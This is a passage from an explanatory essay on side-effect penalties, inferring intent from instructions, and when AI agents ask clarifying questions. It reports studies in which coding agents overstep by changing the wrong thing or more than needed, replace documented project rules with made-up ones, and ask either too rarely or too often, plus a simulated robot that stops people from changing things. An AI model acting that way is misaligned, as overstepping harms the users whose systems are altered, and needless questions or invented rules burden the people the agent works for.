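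Shah and colleagues suggested dividing the inferred reward into the task Alice had been doing, such as walking to the black door, and the standing conditions she kept to while doing it, such as not breaking vases. The robot would then add only the standing conditions to its instruction. In the desk example, it would leave out the position of the papers, which belongs to yesterday's work, so any λ up to 20 gives good behaviour. A program could find the division by comparing several tasks or several people and treating whatever stays the same as a standing condition. Shah and colleagues did not test this, and it requires evidence that a single look at a room may not provide.

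Using the stated reward as the program's first guess at what Alice wants, then adjusting it to fit the room, worked about as well as adding the rewards. But this method assumes that the stated reward is close to the wishes that shaped the room, which is strange because Alice gives an instruction when the room isn't yet as she would like it. Her instruction will therefore differ from those wishes in predictable ways.

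A third approach, based on the formula of Jeon and colleagues, treats the room and the instruction as two pieces of evidence about the same wishes. Suppose the papers on the desk are evidence, by 4 to 1, that Alice wants them there, but she is ten times as likely to ask for a clear desk if she wants them put away as if she wants them left. Together, the evidence favours putting them away by 2.5 to 1. This seems a better way to combine the evidence, and it doesn't need λ. But the robot has to estimate how carefully Alice arranges her desk and words her requests, which may be no easier than choosing λ.

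### Penalising change without inferring wishes

Another family of methods makes no attempt to infer what people want. The robot follows its instruction but pays a penalty for changing things. In the version by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the reward at each step is

stated reward − k × difference from a baseline

where k is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable k, the robot won't break a vase to save a few steps, but it will break eggs to make an omelette, because the omelette earns a large reward. It tells the two apart by how much it stands to gain, without knowing anything about vases or eggs.

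*Relative reachability* measures the difference by averaging, over every possible state of the world, how much harder that state has become to reach. If there are 100 vases and each can be whole or broken, breaking one puts half of all the states out of reach, so the difference is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75. An older measure checked only whether the robot could get back to the baseline, so it reached its maximum with the first broken vase and gave the robot no further reason to spare the other 99. Relative reachability is an improvement, but in this example breaking all 100 vases is still penalized only about twice as much as breaking one.

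The choice of baseline matters just as much:

- If the baseline is the state in which the robot started, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one simulated restaurant, it took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it.
- If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work. A robot that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it.
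- If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot skipped only its latest action, neither problem arises. The robot must also look ahead, or it would pay nothing for putting a vase on a belt that breaks it two steps later.

Turner and colleagues introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which uses a collection of arbitrary reward functions in place of states and measures how much the robot's ability to earn each reward has changed. If the robot could have earned 10, 4 and 6 units under three functions, and after an action could earn 10, 1 and 9, the average change is 2. The method penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. But if none of the chosen functions depended on vases, breaking one might bring no penalty.

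With the third baseline, both measures avoided all the problems that Krakovna and colleagues tested for. The measures can protect things nobody thought to mention, like the distant vase, but they also discourage changes that people want, like the new battery in the train.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) infers purpose from the instruction rather than from the state of the room. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function and checks it in a training world of grass and dirt. Later the robot meets lava, which she never considered. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight through.

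Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that a designer is likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she would truly like *in the training world*. That world had no lava, so she would have written the same function whether she hated lava or loved it. Her silence about lava is not evidence that she is indifferent to it, so the robot should remain uncertain.

The robot may still cross lava even if it is unsure whether doing so is harmful. Suppose it thinks that crossing is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and that the route through the lava saves 2 units. Crossing gains 2 on average, so a robot that goes by the average will cross. If it judges each route by its worst plausible outcome, crossing loses 8 and it goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their inference with similar risk-averse planning, and in their simulations the robot did much better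 than one that took the reward literally. But the same caution could make it avoid a harmless new rug. The method also requires knowing which situations the designer had in mind, and the exact calculation is too hard, so the researchers approximated it.

Coding agents face the same problem when a request is incomplete. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 real sessions and found that in 56 of them, the first instruction left out something the work turned out to need. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project. For example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out may ask for a payment retry feature. The payment records show that customers have usually paid already, so a simple retry would charge them twice.

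Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks with hidden requirements of this kind. Eight leading models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks at the first attempt when given the full requirements, but 3% to 28% when given only the user's partial instruction. Telling a model to treat the instruction as evidence rather than the complete specification raised the share of requirements it met by 16 to 34 percentage points. In 25 of 100 failures the researchers examined, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it had made up, so treating instructions as evidence gives an agent more room both to find purposes and to invent them.

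### How often agents ask

Some facts about what people want are not recorded in the project, so an agent can learn them only by asking. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, many of them deletions, and worded each in 32 ways from precise to vague. The agents could act without human approval. In 56% to 68% of the runs where they acted, depending on the setup, they changed the wrong thing or more than they needed to. The table gives shares of all runs, including those with precise instructions. The first name in each row is the software that connects the model to its tools.

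| Setup | Asked a question | Acted correctly | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 2% | 37% | 46% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 11% | 25% | 32% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 32% | 16% | 33% |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 20% | 28% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 21% | 27% |

The possible damage made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared or live system. This is a serious fault, because the size of a loss matters as much as its probability. If removing the poppy heads could lose only 1 unit, the action would be worth 0.8 and the robot should go ahead. Agents asked more often when it was unclear which object the user meant, perhaps because that gave them an obvious question to ask.

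Agents also miss important gaps in the information they are given. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured several essential facts in each task, which the agent could get only by asking a simulated person. On database questions, four models solved 86% to 91% of tasks within three tries when they had all the facts, but 5% to 39% when they had to notice the gaps and ask. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, asked about 61% of the gaps, and just over half of its questions were relevant. Training improved both a smaller model's questions and its results, so agents can learn this skill.

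An agent can ask about its goal too late for the answer to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents missing information at different points in their work. On one set of tasks, learning the true goal a tenth of the way through raised the chance of succeeding at least once in three tries from 40% to 78%. Learning it 70% of the way through didn't help. In a separate test where agents could choose to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so, on average, about halfway through.

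Stating an assumption is a weak substitute for asking. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions to three deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Most often the agents didn't mention that anything was missing, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, report quality fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't mention a gap. The agents may have noticed mainly the worst gaps, so this doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. The citations remained as accurate as before, which could make it hard for a reader to see that a report had answered the wrong question.

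Newer models do much better when told to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) based 100 tasks on paid software jobs and instructed agents to question a simulated client before starting work. GPT-6 Astra then scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted and delivered working software in 67% of tasks. Across nine models, those that understood the client better also tended to deliver more working software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in ordinary use, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

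### The cost of too much caution

Agents that ask about everything are a burden too. Experiments in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models told only to clarify either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. People may also stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless. But if Alice approved 93% of requests without reading them, asking about the poppy heads would be worth about −1.0, nearly as bad as removing them without asking, even before counting the interruption.

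A robot that leaves everything alone will also make mistakes. If a house has 200 features like the poppy heads, each with a 10% chance of being wanted, the robot will preserve about 20 that people want and about 180 that they don't. It treats old newspapers and cobwebs as if someone had chosen them, which is spurious teleology in practice even if the robot never claims to know why they are there. Leaving a feature alone can also be worth less than 0. Suppose the feature is a missing security check, and leaving it missing is worth −3 if nobody intended it. With a 90% chance that nobody did, doing nothing is worth 0.9 × −3 = −2.7. Changing it would be better, even at −1.1, and asking would be better still.

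One question can often cover many features. If each question carries a penalty of 0.5 units, asking separately about 30 boxes in the hall adds up to 15, while asking Alice which boxes she wants to keep adds up to little more than 0.5. The robot should save separate questions for things that would be hard to replace, and it doesn't need to ask about a cobweb at all.

When nobody is available to answer, the robot can look for a change it can undo. Suppose it puts the poppy heads in a labelled box, and Alice loses only 2 units if she wants them and has to look for them. The expected value of moving them is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. If asking a question would lose more than 0.2 units, moving them is the better choice. A coding agent can similarly switch off an old feature before deleting it. If someone complains, the agent learns that the feature matters. If nobody does, the agent still has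 to consider when anyone would have noticed, because a month without complaints is poor evidence that a feature is unwanted if people use it only once a year.
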